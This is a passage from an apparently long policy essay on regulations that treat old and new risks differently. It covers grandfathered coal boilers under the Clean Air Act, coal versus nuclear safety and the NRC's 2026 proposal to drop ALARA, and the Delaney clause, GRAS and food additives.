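*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the version published in a journal three years later, reports larger effects on the boilers. It estimates that the exemption reduced the yearly chance of retirement by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, and added about 1,150 hours of operation. These figures imply that 4 per cent of boilers would retire each year without the exemption and 1.6 per cent with it. At those rates, 44 out of 100 boilers would still be running after 20 years without the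 exemption, and 72 with it.

The damage estimate fell between the two versions, by much more than the other estimates rose. In 2022 the researchers calculated that applying New Source Review to all the boilers would have prevented about 1.6 million of the 5.2 million tons of sulphur dioxide that the boilers in their calculation emitted in 1998. They valued the damage at $65 billion for that year, falling to a little over $10 billion by 2017. The 2025 version gives a conservative figure of up to $2.5 billion a year, one twenty-sixth of the earlier maximum. Because the estimated effects on retirement and operating hours grew, the fall must come from the years covered, the emissions attributed to the exemption or the value placed on each ton.

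The older figure works out at roughly $40,000 of damage per ton. According to the 2022 paper, its method tended to overstate the total because it valued every ton at the damage done by one additional ton. The $2.5 billion figure is the better one to cite as a cost of grandfathering. It is still a large sum, and it covers only sulphur dioxide.

The estimated effects on the boilers themselves depend heavily on statistical controls, because nearly every exempt boiler was older than nearly every regulated one. The researchers argue that any remaining error probably makes their estimates too low, since newer boilers are more efficient and ought to survive longer. But when they limited the sample to boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, where the two groups are more alike, the effects were in the same direction but smaller. They attribute the smaller effects partly to boilers they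 had assigned to the wrong group.

The exemption made less difference in states with strict sulphur rules of their own, as one would expect if the cost advantage caused the result. This variation between states is more persuasive than any single average. The effect also faded over time, and its impact on operating hours was no longer statistically significant after about 2010, when gas became cheap and new environmental rules were on the way.

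*Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival* (Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, 2020) compared emission limits for new and existing coal plants in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. According to Bialek and colleagues' summary, plants were significantly older when they retired where the gap between the limits was wider. Countries differ in many other ways that affect when a coal plant closes, so this comparison is less precise than one between boilers in the same country. It does make it unlikely that the American result is due to a peculiarity of American law.

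### Whether strict rules for new boilers raised emissions

An exemption can keep old boilers running without making the whole regulation counterproductive. Showing that a strict rule for new boilers did more harm than good requires comparing actual emissions with what they would have been under a weaker rule. Bialek and colleagues instead compared actual outcomes with a scenario in which New Source Review applied to every boiler.

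Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, simulated both with a model of a boiler owner. Each year the owner decides whether to scrap the boiler, whether to replace it with one that burns coal or another fuel, whether to add a scrubber, whether to buy cleaner coal, and how much fuel to burn. An owner who scraps an exempt boiler loses the exemption permanently. Heutel fitted the model to data on about 1,800 American boilers a year between 1985 and 1995. In 1985, 87 per cent were exempt from the 1970 performance standards.

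He then made the standards for new boilers 10 per cent stricter in the model. As the theory predicts, owners built fewer new boilers because the exemption had become more valuable. But ten years later, emissions were 10 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. When he made the standards 10 per cent looser, owners replaced more of their old boilers, and emissions rose by 4 per cent.

The explanation is the fuel that the new boilers burned. In the worked example, the replacement is always cleaner than the plant it replaces. In Heutel's model, nearly all the boilers that the stricter standard discouraged were new coal boilers, and there were fewer coal boilers overall. Some of the cancelled projects would therefore have replaced oil or gas boilers with coal boilers, which emit much more sulphur dioxide, so blocking those projects reduced pollution.

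This weakens the case for applying the consistency objection to coal by loosening the rule for new plants. But Heutel's results do not justify the exemption for old plants either. When he abolished it in the model from 1985, owners scrapped 350 more boilers in the first year, and by 1995 emissions were 60 per cent lower. The reduction was still about 55 per cent when he did not let owners switch fuels, because many installed scrubbers instead.

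The size of this second result depends heavily on how the model represents the standards. Heutel represented them as a tax on emissions per unit of fuel. When he taxed total emissions instead, ending the exemption reduced emissions by only about 5 per cent, because owners could cut their tax by running old boilers less instead of replacing them. He considers the first version closer to the law, and the text of the standards, which limited emissions per unit of fuel, supports him. Still, neither number deserves much weight, since one change to the model cut the estimated reduction from 60 to 5 per cent. The results for slightly stricter and slightly looser standards barely changed.

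Earlier research on power plants had also found that regulation affected investment more clearly than pollution. According to Stavins, a 1993 study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue estimated that environmental regulation made plants more than 22 per cent older between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions. One possible reason is that new coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so replacing an old plant brought less benefit than before. Maloney and Brady, however, had concluded in 1988 that regulation delayed the retirement of old plants and that the delay harmed the environment.

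The clearest case of a rule that raised pollution is the emission standards that applied to new American cars from 1981. According to calculations by Howard Gruenspecht, reported by Stavins, the standards made new cars more expensive, which reduced sales by 2 to 5 per cent over five years and kept older, dirtier cars on the road. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1 per cent over the first four years and hydrocarbon emissions by up to 2 per cent, while nitrogen oxides fell from the start. After six years, emissions of all three were lower than they would have been without the standards, and by 1990 hydrocarbon emissions were 15 per cent lower.

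So a strict rule for new sources can increase pollution, but for American cars the increase was small and brief. Stavins points out that cars are replaced quickly, but power plants last for decades, so a similar effect there could persist for much longer. But Heutel's simulation suggests that no such increase occurred for sulphur dioxide from power plants, at least for modest changes in the standards.

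### Rules that reached the old plants

Part of the Clean Air Act burdened old plants most. When air pollution in a county exceeded a federal limit, the government designated the county a *nonattainment* area, and state and local officials pressed its existing plants to cut their pollution. In *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021) digitised records of almost every fossil-fuel power plant in the United States over those years and compared coal plants in nonattainment counties with coal plants elsewhere. They measured productivity as how much electricity a plant produced from its fuel, labour and capital, and did not count the benefit of cleaner air.

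Nonattainment reduced productivity by 16 per cent, and the losses fell only on plants built before 1963. The first Clean Air Act, passed that year, gave the federal government authority to control air pollution but led to almost no enforcement. Even so, utilities seem to have expected stricter rules to follow. After 1963 they designed plants with taller chimneys and better equipment for catching soot, and they tended to avoid building in counties where the government monitored the air. When these rules came in the 1970s, the newer plants could adapt at much lower cost.

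Utilities also offset about half of the total loss of productivity by shifting production from old plants to plants that had opened after 1972. But under New Source Review, old plants ran more than they otherwise would have. The two results are compatible because Clay and colleagues studied the rules for polluted counties, and Bialek and colleagues found that the exemption from New Source Review was worth less in those counties. An old plant gains little from a federal exemption if local officials make it clean up anyway.

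In counties with clean air, the Clean Air Act's federal sulphur controls were stricter on new plants. In counties with dirty air, new plants faced the strictest legal requirements, but old plants lost more productivity. For premise 1, it is therefore too simple to say that the Act was stricter on new plants.

### When an exemption is defensible

Stavins gives three reasons why governments grandfather existing plants. First, fitting new equipment to an old plant often costs more than including it in a new one. Second, it seems unfair to change the rules after someone has invested. Third, the owners of existing plants have more political influence than people who have yet to build one. The first two reasons can justify an exemption on its merits, while the third explains why a legislature might have to accept one.

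The cost argument for exempting an old plant depends on how long the plant will last. Suppose that fitting a scrubber to an old plant costs $100 million and prevents 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. If the plant will close in five years, that comes to $2,000 a ton. Building the same scrubber into a new plant for $75 million and running it for 30 years costs only $250 a ton, so it makes sense to regulate the new plant and exempt the old one until it closes. But the exemption gives the owner a reason to keep the old plant open. If it runs for 25 years instead of five, the scrubber would have cost $400 a ton, and the case for the exemption is much weaker. Congress made roughly this mistake in 1977, when it assumed that coal plants would close after their normal lifetime and then passed a law that made closing them more expensive.

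The argument that owners relied on earlier law is stronger for some owners than for others. The legal economist Steven Shavell's 2008 paper "On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering" examines this argument for people who took durable precautions to comply with an old rule before the government adopted a new one. For example, an old filter might prevent harm worth 60, while a newer one costs 70 and prevents harm worth 100. A newcomer with no filter should buy the newer one because it prevents more harm than it costs. Someone who already owns the older filter would pay 70 to prevent an additional 40 in harm, so society is better off if the law lets them keep it until it wears out.

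This reasoning supports protecting owners who did something useful under the old rule. It is much weaker for a coal plant with no sulphur controls, whose owner would prevent the full 100 by installing the newer filter. Clay and colleagues' history also weakens the owners' claim that the rule surprised them, at least for plants designed after 1963. Exempting those plants gives the least prudent builders the same protection as the ones who prepared. Companies that expect exemptions may even hurry to build before a rule takes effect. Bialek and colleagues doubt that this happened in 1977, because the deadline for starting construction came only 13 months after the amendments passed and coal plants take years to plan.

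Existing owners can be treated fairly without an exemption that ends when the plant closes. The sulphur dioxide trading programme gave owners free permits based on how much fuel their plants had burned between 1985 and 1987. Owners kept receiving the same number after a plant retired and could sell them, so the free permits gave them no reason to keep an old boiler running. Under New Source Review, owners benefit from the exemption only if they keep using the boiler. Stavins recommends gradually replacing such exemptions with a cap on total emissions and tradable permits, so that old and new plants have the same incentive to cut each ton. This would mean tightening the rules for old plants as well as changing those for new ones.

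The political argument for the exemption is that Congress might not have been able to pass the Clean Air Act without it. In the 1960s, California's car owners had defeated a requirement to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road, and the owners of coal plants might have defeated a similar one. If legislators had to choose between an Act with exemptions and no Act, the Act with exemptions was probably better. The EPA estimated that the Act produced more than $22 trillion in public health benefits between 1970 and 1990. That total covers every part of the Act, including the rules for cars and for polluted counties, so it does not prove that the standards for new boilers were worthwhile by themselves. It also does not show that the exemption had to be permanent.

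Bialek and colleagues conclude that an exemption for long-lived equipment needs a well-designed end date. The same reasoning would apply to AI models exempted because of their release date, if people kept using them for long enough. Setting an end date in 1977 need not have been a large concession, because Senator Baker expected most of the plants already over 20 years old to be gone within another 20. On his forecast, a 1997 deadline would have affected few of them.

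## Nuclear power and coal under different safety standards

Coal and nuclear plants both produce electricity, so their harms can be compared per unit generated, as Huber wanted a single power-safety agency to do. Comparing them also tests the consistency objection more fully than comparing old and new boilers does, because the first reactors introduced a new kind of hazard as well as a new source of electricity.

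### Radiation from the chimney

Coal contains traces of radioactive uranium and thorium, and some of this material leaves the chimney with the ash. In *Radiological Impact of Airborne Effluents of Coal-Fired and Nuclear Power Plants* (1977), McBride, Moore and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory compared the radiation doses that people nearby would receive from this ash and from the gases that reactors release in normal operation. They modelled a coal plant and the two standard types of American reactor, each with a capacity of 1,000 megawatts, at the same Midwestern site, with the weather of St Louis and 3.5 million people within 88.5 kilometres. They assumed that the coal had one part per million of uranium and two of thorium, which they considered reasonable American averages, and that the plant released 1 per cent of its ash, roughly what federal rules then allowed.

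*Radiological impact of airborne effluents of coal and nuclear plants*, published in *Science* in 1978, used a model to compare the radiation doses that a coal plant and nuclear reactors would give the surrounding population. The doses are in person-rem, the sum of everyone's dose in *rem*, a unit of radiation dose adjusted for biological harm. In a year, the whole-body dose was 21 person-rem from the coal plant and 13 from each reactor. The dose to bone was 225 person-rem for coal and about 20 for the reactors.

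The study shows that both kinds of plant release very little radiation when they work normally, though people often wrongly cite this result as proof that coal plants are highly radioactive. Spread over 3.5 million people, 21 person-rem is 0.006 millirem each (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem), while the average American received about 130 millirem a year from natural sources. Someone who lived at the coal plant's boundary and grew all their food there would have received 1.9 millirem. The study leaves out reactor accidents, mining, spent fuel, heaps of coal ash and all non-radioactive pollutants.

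The ranking also depends on how much local food people eat and how much ash the coal plant releases. McBride and colleagues assumed that people ate only local food, which is how most of the coal plant's radioactivity reached them. If they ate none, the whole-body dose from coal fell to 1.2 person-rem, below the 3.1 and 4.3 from the two reactors, although coal still gave the higher dose to bone. But the average coal plant in 1972 released 8 per cent of its ash, which would multiply the coal doses by eight.

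The study does contain a literal example of premise 1, in which the law treated the same kind of harm differently depending on which plant caused it. Federal design guides limited the dose from a reactor's iodine and particle emissions to 15 millirem a year for any organ of a neighbour. The model coal plant gave its nearest neighbour 18.2 millirem to the bone, but the guides did not apply to coal. One of the model reactors exceeded the limit for the thyroid, and its owner would have had to change the design. The harm from these doses was trivial, though, and coal kills people in other ways.

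### Deaths per unit of electricity

Coal smoke contains fine particles and sulphur dioxide, which forms more particles in the air, and people who breathe them die earlier from heart and lung disease. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Health Effects Attributable to Coal and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Alternatives* (1977), a staff draft whose tables the agency revised the following year, added up deaths across each fuel cycle, from mining to waste disposal. For about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity, a year's output from a large plant, it estimated 15 to 120 deaths from coal and 0.59 to 1.7 from nuclear power. The middle estimates were 42 and 1.0. Collisions with coal trains at level crossings accounted for 1.2 deaths, more than the middle estimate for the whole nuclear fuel cycle. When the staff assumed that coal plants supplied the nuclear industry's electricity, most of which went to enriching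 uranium, the nuclear figure rose to 2.9.

Hannah Ritchie's more recent comparison for Our World in Data, "What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?", also gives coal a much higher death rate, about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour compared with 0.03 for nuclear power, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. The nuclear figure depends on how many eventual cancers one attributes to Chernobyl, and estimates of the death toll range from a few hundred to about 60,000. But reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours in total, so even 60,000 deaths would add only 0.6 per terawatt-hour.

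The coal figure depends on the period measured. In "Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation" (Science, 2023), Lucas Henneman and colleagues traced particles from 480 American coal units and compared people's exposure with death records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They attributed 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020 to these particles, which were about twice as deadly as fine particles in general. The yearly toll averaged about 43,000 until 2007 and fell to about 1,600 by 2020.

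Only part of that fall came from burning less coal. American coal plants generated nearly 2,000 terawatt-hours a year in the earlier period and a little under 800 in 2020, so deaths per terawatt-hour fell from about 22 to about 2. Owners had fitted scrubbers and closed many of the dirtiest plants, including old boilers of the kind the Clean Air Act had exempted. Using 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour for an American coal plant today therefore exaggerates its harm about tenfold, at least if Medicare patients account for most of the deaths. At 2 deaths per terawatt-hour, coal is still more than three times as deadly as nuclear power on the most pessimistic estimates for Chernobyl, and far more deadly on the rest of these estimates.

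### What happened when reactors closed

If strict rules stop utilities from building reactors and they burn coal instead, the rules cause deaths. Nobody can directly measure the effect of reactors that were never built, but economists have studied what replaced reactors that stopped running.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators intensified their inspections of nuclear plants, and in 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two large ones over safety problems. Coal plants in the region replaced nearly all of the lost output. In a 2017 paper in Nature Energy, Edson Severnini compared places by how much their local coal generation increased. He found that where it increased most, particle pollution rose and birth weights fell, by more than 100 grams in the worst-affected places. He was cautious about the health result because it rests on a small number of counties.

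Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity in the years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data and machine learning to estimate how much each remaining plant would have generated had the reactors stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper, "The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out", estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and a total cost of $12 billion. The version published in 2022 lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, with deaths still accounting for most of it.

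In Japan, utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, electricity prices rose, and people heated their homes less. In a 2019 working paper, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where prices rose by different amounts, up to 38 per cent. In 21 cities with 28 per cent of the country's population, they attributed at least 1,280 deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. The regions that lost the most nuclear power also faced strong appeals to save electricity, so prices may not explain all of these deaths.

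These studies use different data and assumptions, but all support the claim that shutting down a reactor can kill people. However, they all concern existing reactors, and in Germany and Japan a political reaction to an accident led to the shutdowns. They do not measure how many new reactors strict entry rules prevented. American utilities also cancelled reactors because electricity demand grew more slowly than forecast and interest rates were high.

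The harm from blocking a new reactor also depends on what people use instead. A reactor that displaces 7 terawatt-hours of coal power a year prevents about 154 deaths annually at the American death rate from coal power in the early 2000s, but about 14 at the 2020 rate. It prevents even fewer if it mostly displaces gas or wind, or supplies demand that would otherwise have gone unmet.

### The no-threshold model

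American radiation rules are based on the *linear no-threshold model*, under which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and even the smallest dose adds some risk. The expected number of deaths therefore depends only on the population dose. A thousand people who receive one rem each and a million people who receive a thousandth of a rem each have the same population dose, 1,000 person-rem, so the expected number of extra cancers is the same in both groups.

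Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports an official estimate that 25 millirem a year for 70 years would cause 0.09 fatal cancers per 100 people. That is about one death per 2,000 person-rem. At this rate, routine radiation from McBride's model coal plant would kill about one person a century.

Direct evidence for the model is good at high doses, from studies of atomic bomb survivors, but poor at low doses. Suppose 1,000 people each receive one rem. The model predicts half an extra death, but about 200 of them will die of solid cancers anyway, and chance could easily move that number up or down by a dozen. Results from two large studies of radiation workers are so far consistent with a straight line at low doses for some cancers. But cells can repair damaged DNA, so the risk at very low doses may be smaller than the model predicts.

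In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump called the model and the rule built on it unscientific. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports his complaint that plants had to protect people against radiation "below naturally occurring levels". If the model is right, an extra millirem does the same harm whether people get 100 millirem from nature or none, so protection at that level is reasonable unless it costs more than it is worth.

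### A rule with no stopping point

The ALARA rule requires nuclear operators to keep radiation doses *as low as reasonably achievable*, in addition to meeting fixed limits of 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem a year for members of the public. An operator whose workers receive 1 rem a year is within the limit but must still reduce the dose if it reasonably can.

Suppose 100 maintenance workers each receive half a rem a year, for a total of 50 person-rem. A shield costing $100,000 a year would remove 40 person-rem a year, at $2,500 per person-rem. A second shield at the same price would remove 8 of the remaining 10, at $12,500 per person-rem. Zhang reports an example threshold from official guidance of $5,200 per person-rem, which works out to about $10 million per death avoided. By that standard, the operator should buy only the first shield.

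Under a fixed limit, the operator need not buy even the first shield, although it is cheap for the harm it prevents, because the workers already receive only a tenth of the dose the law allows. An inspector who demands every available reduction would require both shields and then further ones, with no stopping point. This is particularly bad for innovation if inspectors judge what is reasonable by what a company can afford. A company that invents a cheaper reactor can then afford more protection, so it may have to spend its savings on smaller and smaller reductions in dose.

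The early ALARA rules for reactor releases, as McBride and colleagues described them in 1977, required extra equipment only if it cost less than about $1,000 per person-rem avoided. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected petitions to abolish ALARA, saying that the rule required reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. In 2026 the NRC's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* repeated this interpretation but concluded that operators and inspectors had often applied the rule "without a reasonable stopping point". It added that companies generally spend well above the official value to avoid a person-rem.

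This is a kind of over-strictness, but it is only indirectly linked to new-risk bias, because ALARA applies to old reactors as well as new ones, and to hospitals. It does treat radiation more strictly than coal smoke, since no American rule requires every coal plant to keep reducing its emissions as far as is reasonable. If the rules for radiation and coal smoke followed the same $10 million standard, much of the money now spent on preventing the last few person-rem of exposure would probably go to scrubbers.

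### Safety goals for accidents

Since 1986, the NRC has had safety goals for accidents, under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of sudden death from other accidents or to their risk of dying of cancer from other causes. The agency translated these into annual risks of about one in two million for sudden death and one in 500,000 for cancer death. Its staff also use a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core. Unlike ALARA as inspectors came to apply it, these standards specify a level of risk at which a plant is safe enough. The NRC uses them to judge regulations and designs, but meeting them is not by itself enough to get a licence.

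Stuart Russell's argument about AI started from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million a year. The American benchmark for core damage is a thousand times looser, and with just under 100 reactors it allows about one damaged core a century. Core damage need not harm the public, as Three Mile Island showed, and designers of newer reactors claim much lower probabilities. Still, anyone who derives a risk tolerance for AI from "the nuclear standard" should specify which standard they mean.

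Coal power could not have come close to meeting the cancer goal. Henneman's estimate implies that coal particles killed about 1.4 in every 1,000 older Americans a year in the early 2000s, about 700 times the goal of one in 500,000. The comparison is rough, because the goal covers accidents at a single plant and people of all ages, but those differences are much too small to explain the whole gap.

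### Whether nuclear power should face stricter rules

Defenders of strict nuclear regulation can reply that the rules are the reason for the low death rate. This is a strong objection, and the same selection problem weakened Huber's comparison of new and old products. Chernobyl had no containment building of the kind that American regulators required. The rate of 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour does not show that reactors would be equally safe without containment, backup cooling or trained operators.

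But the reply justifies some rules better than others. Strict rules against accidents may prevent thousands of deaths, while lowering an already low routine radiation dose by a few millirem cannot prevent many, even if the no-threshold model is exactly right. A good overall safety record is no reason to think that every rule contributed to it.

A second defence of stricter standards for nuclear power is that reactor accidents are rare and their harm is concentrated. A coal plant's victims die one by one over a wide area, whereas a reactor accident can empty a region and, as in Japan, lead a government to stop every other reactor in the country. Deaths per terawatt-hour don't measure the loss of abandoned towns. This justifies some extra strictness about accidents, for the reasons Gillette and Krier gave, but it has to be weighed against the difference in deaths. If a severe accident kills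 10,000 people, a reactor would need to have one about every 700 years to kill as many people as even the cleaner coal plant of 2020. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate they would have had nearly 30 such accidents. Only Chernobyl could plausibly count as one. The record is too short to rule out much worse accidents, but they would have to be very much worse, or far more frequent, to make nuclear power deadlier than coal.

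The least convincing defence is that coal's harm, though large, is known and bounded. People were used to coal, but they didn't understand its harm well. The official 1970s estimate of that harm spanned a factor of eight, and Henneman's team found in 2023 that coal particles were about twice as deadly as regulators would have assumed from research on fine particles in general. Coal is also the largest source of carbon dioxide from electricity, and the damage from climate change is neither well known nor clearly bounded.

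Premise 2 therefore holds for part of the extra strictness applied to nuclear power. Requiring more protection against a meltdown than against an ordinary industrial accident is defensible, but it is much harder to defend spending more to prevent a death from small, routine radiation doses than to prevent a death from coal smoke.

### The proposal to abolish ALARA

Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to reconsider the no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. In July 2026 the agency proposed keeping the model and dropping ALARA. It found no scientific support for a threshold dose below which radiation is harmless, and noted research suggesting that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the yearly limit for workers.

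The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would replace ALARA with what it calls a graded approach, in which operators take more precautions as doses approach the limit. According to Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, employers would train workers who expect more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem, as the rules already require. Below the limit, an operator could decline to add protection by showing that it costs too much per person-rem.

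The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying "Our radiation dose limits remain unchanged". The proposal keeps the basic numbers but makes them easier to exceed. A worker could receive 10 rem in one year if the total over five years stayed within 25 rem, and operators could apply for higher public limits case by case. Plants would have to consider corrective action when radioactive releases reached 25 millirem a year, up from 10.

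In Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*, Nieh compares the radiation rule to telling drivers on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit to go as slowly as is reasonably achievable. Drivers would not know whether that meant 50 or 25. The analogy captures the uncertainty facing a reactor designer, though many American states do require drivers to go slower than the posted limit in fog or on ice.

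Critics see a contradiction in keeping the model while dropping ALARA, which they say follows from it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) objects that workers and the public could receive higher doses just to save the industry money. On the agency's own assumptions, a worker who received the full 5 rem in a year would have about a one in 400 chance of a fatal cancer from that year's work. The limit alone is therefore weak protection, and ALARA helped keep doses far below it. But the model does not require ALARA as inspectors applied it. Someone who accepts that every millirem does some harm can still refuse to spend $50 million to prevent one death, and the proposal's cost test is one way to decide how much is too much to spend. A stronger criticism is that the operator may use the test to justify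 doing less, while nothing clearly requires it to buy protection that passes.

Health physicists were divided on the details. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University told Nuclear News that people had "consistently misinterpreted" ALARA, but he called the expected savings "quite small". Nicole Martinez of Clemson University favoured the graded approach but thought that employers should monitor individual doses from 0.1 rem. She also thought that extending the yearly limit would not be sensible without considering a worker's lifetime dose.

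The agency expects the industry to save only $9.5 million a year, about one cent per megawatt-hour of American nuclear electricity. Including regulators' savings, the total is about $10.5 million. At $5,200 per person-rem, an increase in the population dose of 2,000 person-rem a year, or about one expected death, would cancel out these savings. The estimate omits benefits that the agency could not quantify. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, McDermott (2026) reports that Nieh expects little change at existing plants and faster progress on new, smaller reactors. If he is right, the main gain will come from reactors that would otherwise not get built, and its size will depend on what they replace. So far, the official figures give little support to the idea that ALARA is the reason nuclear power is expensive.

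Executive Order 14300 gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 18 months to issue final rules, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. That deadline passed on 23 November 2026. The agency published a final rule on contested licensing hearings that month, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). But it appears not to have issued the final radiation rule by the deadline, and ALARA seems to have remained in force.

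## Food additives, drugs and chemicals judged by their date of arrival

In food law, the same molecule can be legal or illegal depending on how it got into the food. Safrole helped give root beer its flavour until 1960, when the FDA banned it as an additive because it caused liver cancer in rats. Nutmeg and black pepper naturally contain small amounts of safrole, and both are still sold.

### The Delaney clause and its exceptions

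In 1958 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before using a new food additive. The law's *Delaney clause* forbids the agency to approve any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in animals, because it estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at one in nine million for one and one in 19 billion for the other. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that a similar clause for colours allowed no exception for tiny risks. Even if all 240 million Americans had used the second dye, the expected number of cancers from it over their lifetimes would have been about 0.01.

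The law is looser on poisons that occur naturally in food. A food with an added poison is illegal if the poison "may" make it harmful, but a food with a natural poison is illegal only if the amount would "ordinarily" make it harmful. This distinction depends on the poison's origin rather than the product's age. In 1967 plant breeders released a new potato, the Lenape, and nobody needed permission to sell it because it was a potato. It turned out to contain dangerous levels of the toxins that potatoes make to protect themselves, and the breeders withdrew it three years later.

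A substance also needs no approval if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe (GRAS). According to the FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)*, a company can rely on a long history of consumption only if people ate the substance before 1958. For newer substances, the company needs as much scientific evidence as it would for an additive.

So far this fits premise 1, but the company itself judges whether the evidence is good enough and need not tell the FDA. *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an FDA economic analysis from August 2026, assumes that companies sell between 1,000 and 3,000 substances on this basis without having notified the agency. Companies filed 1,309 voluntary notices between 1998 and March 2025. Of the 1,215 the FDA had dealt with, it raised no questions about 961, stopped evaluating 231 at the company's request, and found 23 inadequate. The low failure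 rate is weak evidence about the unreported substances, because a company with a weak case can withdraw its notice or never file one.

American food law is therefore very strict about some new substances and hardly looks at others. Huber's complaint that regulators treat new products as guilty until proven innocent is right about the strict part of the statute. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. made the opposite complaint at his confirmation hearing as health secretary in January 2025, and was right about another part of the statute when he said that GRAS treats any new chemical as "innocent until proven guilty" (quoted in JD Supra's *FDA's Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS*).

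### Cyclamate and saccharin

One of Huber's favourite examples was that the United States had banned the artificial sweetener cyclamate and kept saccharin, while Canada had done the reverse. He argued that one of the two countries must have banned the safer product. As with the plastic and glass bottles, the FDA had no legal power to compare the two sweeteners.

The example of saccharin and cyclamate is weaker evidence of new-risk bias than it looks. Chemists discovered saccharin in 1879 and cyclamate in 1937, but both were in use before 1958 and on the FDA's original GRAS list. The agency banned cyclamate in 1969, after rats fed a mixture of the two developed bladder tumours. Americans who wanted to avoid sugar could switch to saccharin. When a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed saccharin in 1977, the FDA proposed to ban that too, but by then it was the only artificial sweetener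 left on the American market. Dieters and diabetics protested, and Congress blocked the ban. This supports Huber's view that legislators protect products with organised customers, but the age of the two sweeteners does not explain why only cyclamate was banned.

The sweetener aspartame is a better example because it really was new. The FDA could not approve it simply for being safer than saccharin, and approved it only after a ten-year delay.

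Later research largely cleared both of the older sweeteners. High doses of saccharin form a deposit in rats' urine that irritates the bladder, but this does not happen in people. FDA reviewers concluded in 1984 that cyclamate did not cause cancer, yet it remains illegal in American food. So neither country's ban is likely to have prevented many cancers, and Huber's contrast between a safe and a dangerous sweetener probably had no basis. The stronger criticism is that the Delaney clause required the FDA to act on a rat tumour without considering whether it indicated a risk to people.

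### Natural pesticides and the dispute over rodent tests

Plants make their own poisons to deter insects and fungi. Ames, Profet and Gold (1990), in *Dietary pesticides (99.99% all natural)*, calculated that these natural pesticides make up 99.99 per cent by weight of the pesticides in the American diet. They put the average intake at about 1.5 grams a day, compared with 0.09 milligrams of synthetic residues. Researchers had tested only 52 of the natural pesticides in high-dose animal cancer studies, and 27 caused cancer in rodents. Those 27 occur in many common foods.

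Ames and Gold thought it more likely that the animal tests were misleading than that fruit and vegetables were dangerous. In *Dietary carcinogens, environmental pollution, and cancer* (1990), they noted that about half of all chemicals tested in animals, natural or synthetic, had caused cancer. They blamed the practice of giving animals the maximum tolerated dose, roughly the most an animal can take without becoming obviously ill. Such a dose can kill cells, the surviving cells divide to replace them, and each division is another opportunity for a mutation. A chemical could therefore cause cancer in a rat at a very high dose and pose little or no risk in the amounts people eat.

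Critics replied that researchers tend to test chemicals they already suspect, which inflates the proportion found to cause cancer. Fung, Barrett and Huff reported in 1995 that, in the American government's testing programme, about two-thirds of the chemicals chosen on suspicion caused cancer, compared with about a fifth of those chosen because many people were exposed to them. Some chemicals also cause tumours at doses too low to kill many cells. Other critics argued that people have evolved to cope with natural poisons but not synthetic ones. A companion paper, *Nature's chemicals and synthetic chemicals* (1990), answered that the body's general defences work against both.

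The critics had a good case against treating half of all chemicals as carcinogens, but that case doesn't justify a law that ignores dose. Weight is also a crude measure of risk, since a milligram of one carcinogen can be far more dangerous than a gram of another. In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that most individual chemicals in the diet, natural or synthetic, occur at levels too low to cause much cancer. The same year, Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" instead.

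This research supports premise 1, if "natural" can stand in for "old", but it gives much weaker support to premise 2. To show that strict rules on synthetic pesticides harmed people, one would need evidence that the rules led to something worse, for instance by making fruit and vegetables so expensive that people ate fewer of them. Ames worried about this, but counting natural carcinogens cannot show that it happened.

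### Trans fats and the revision of the food rules

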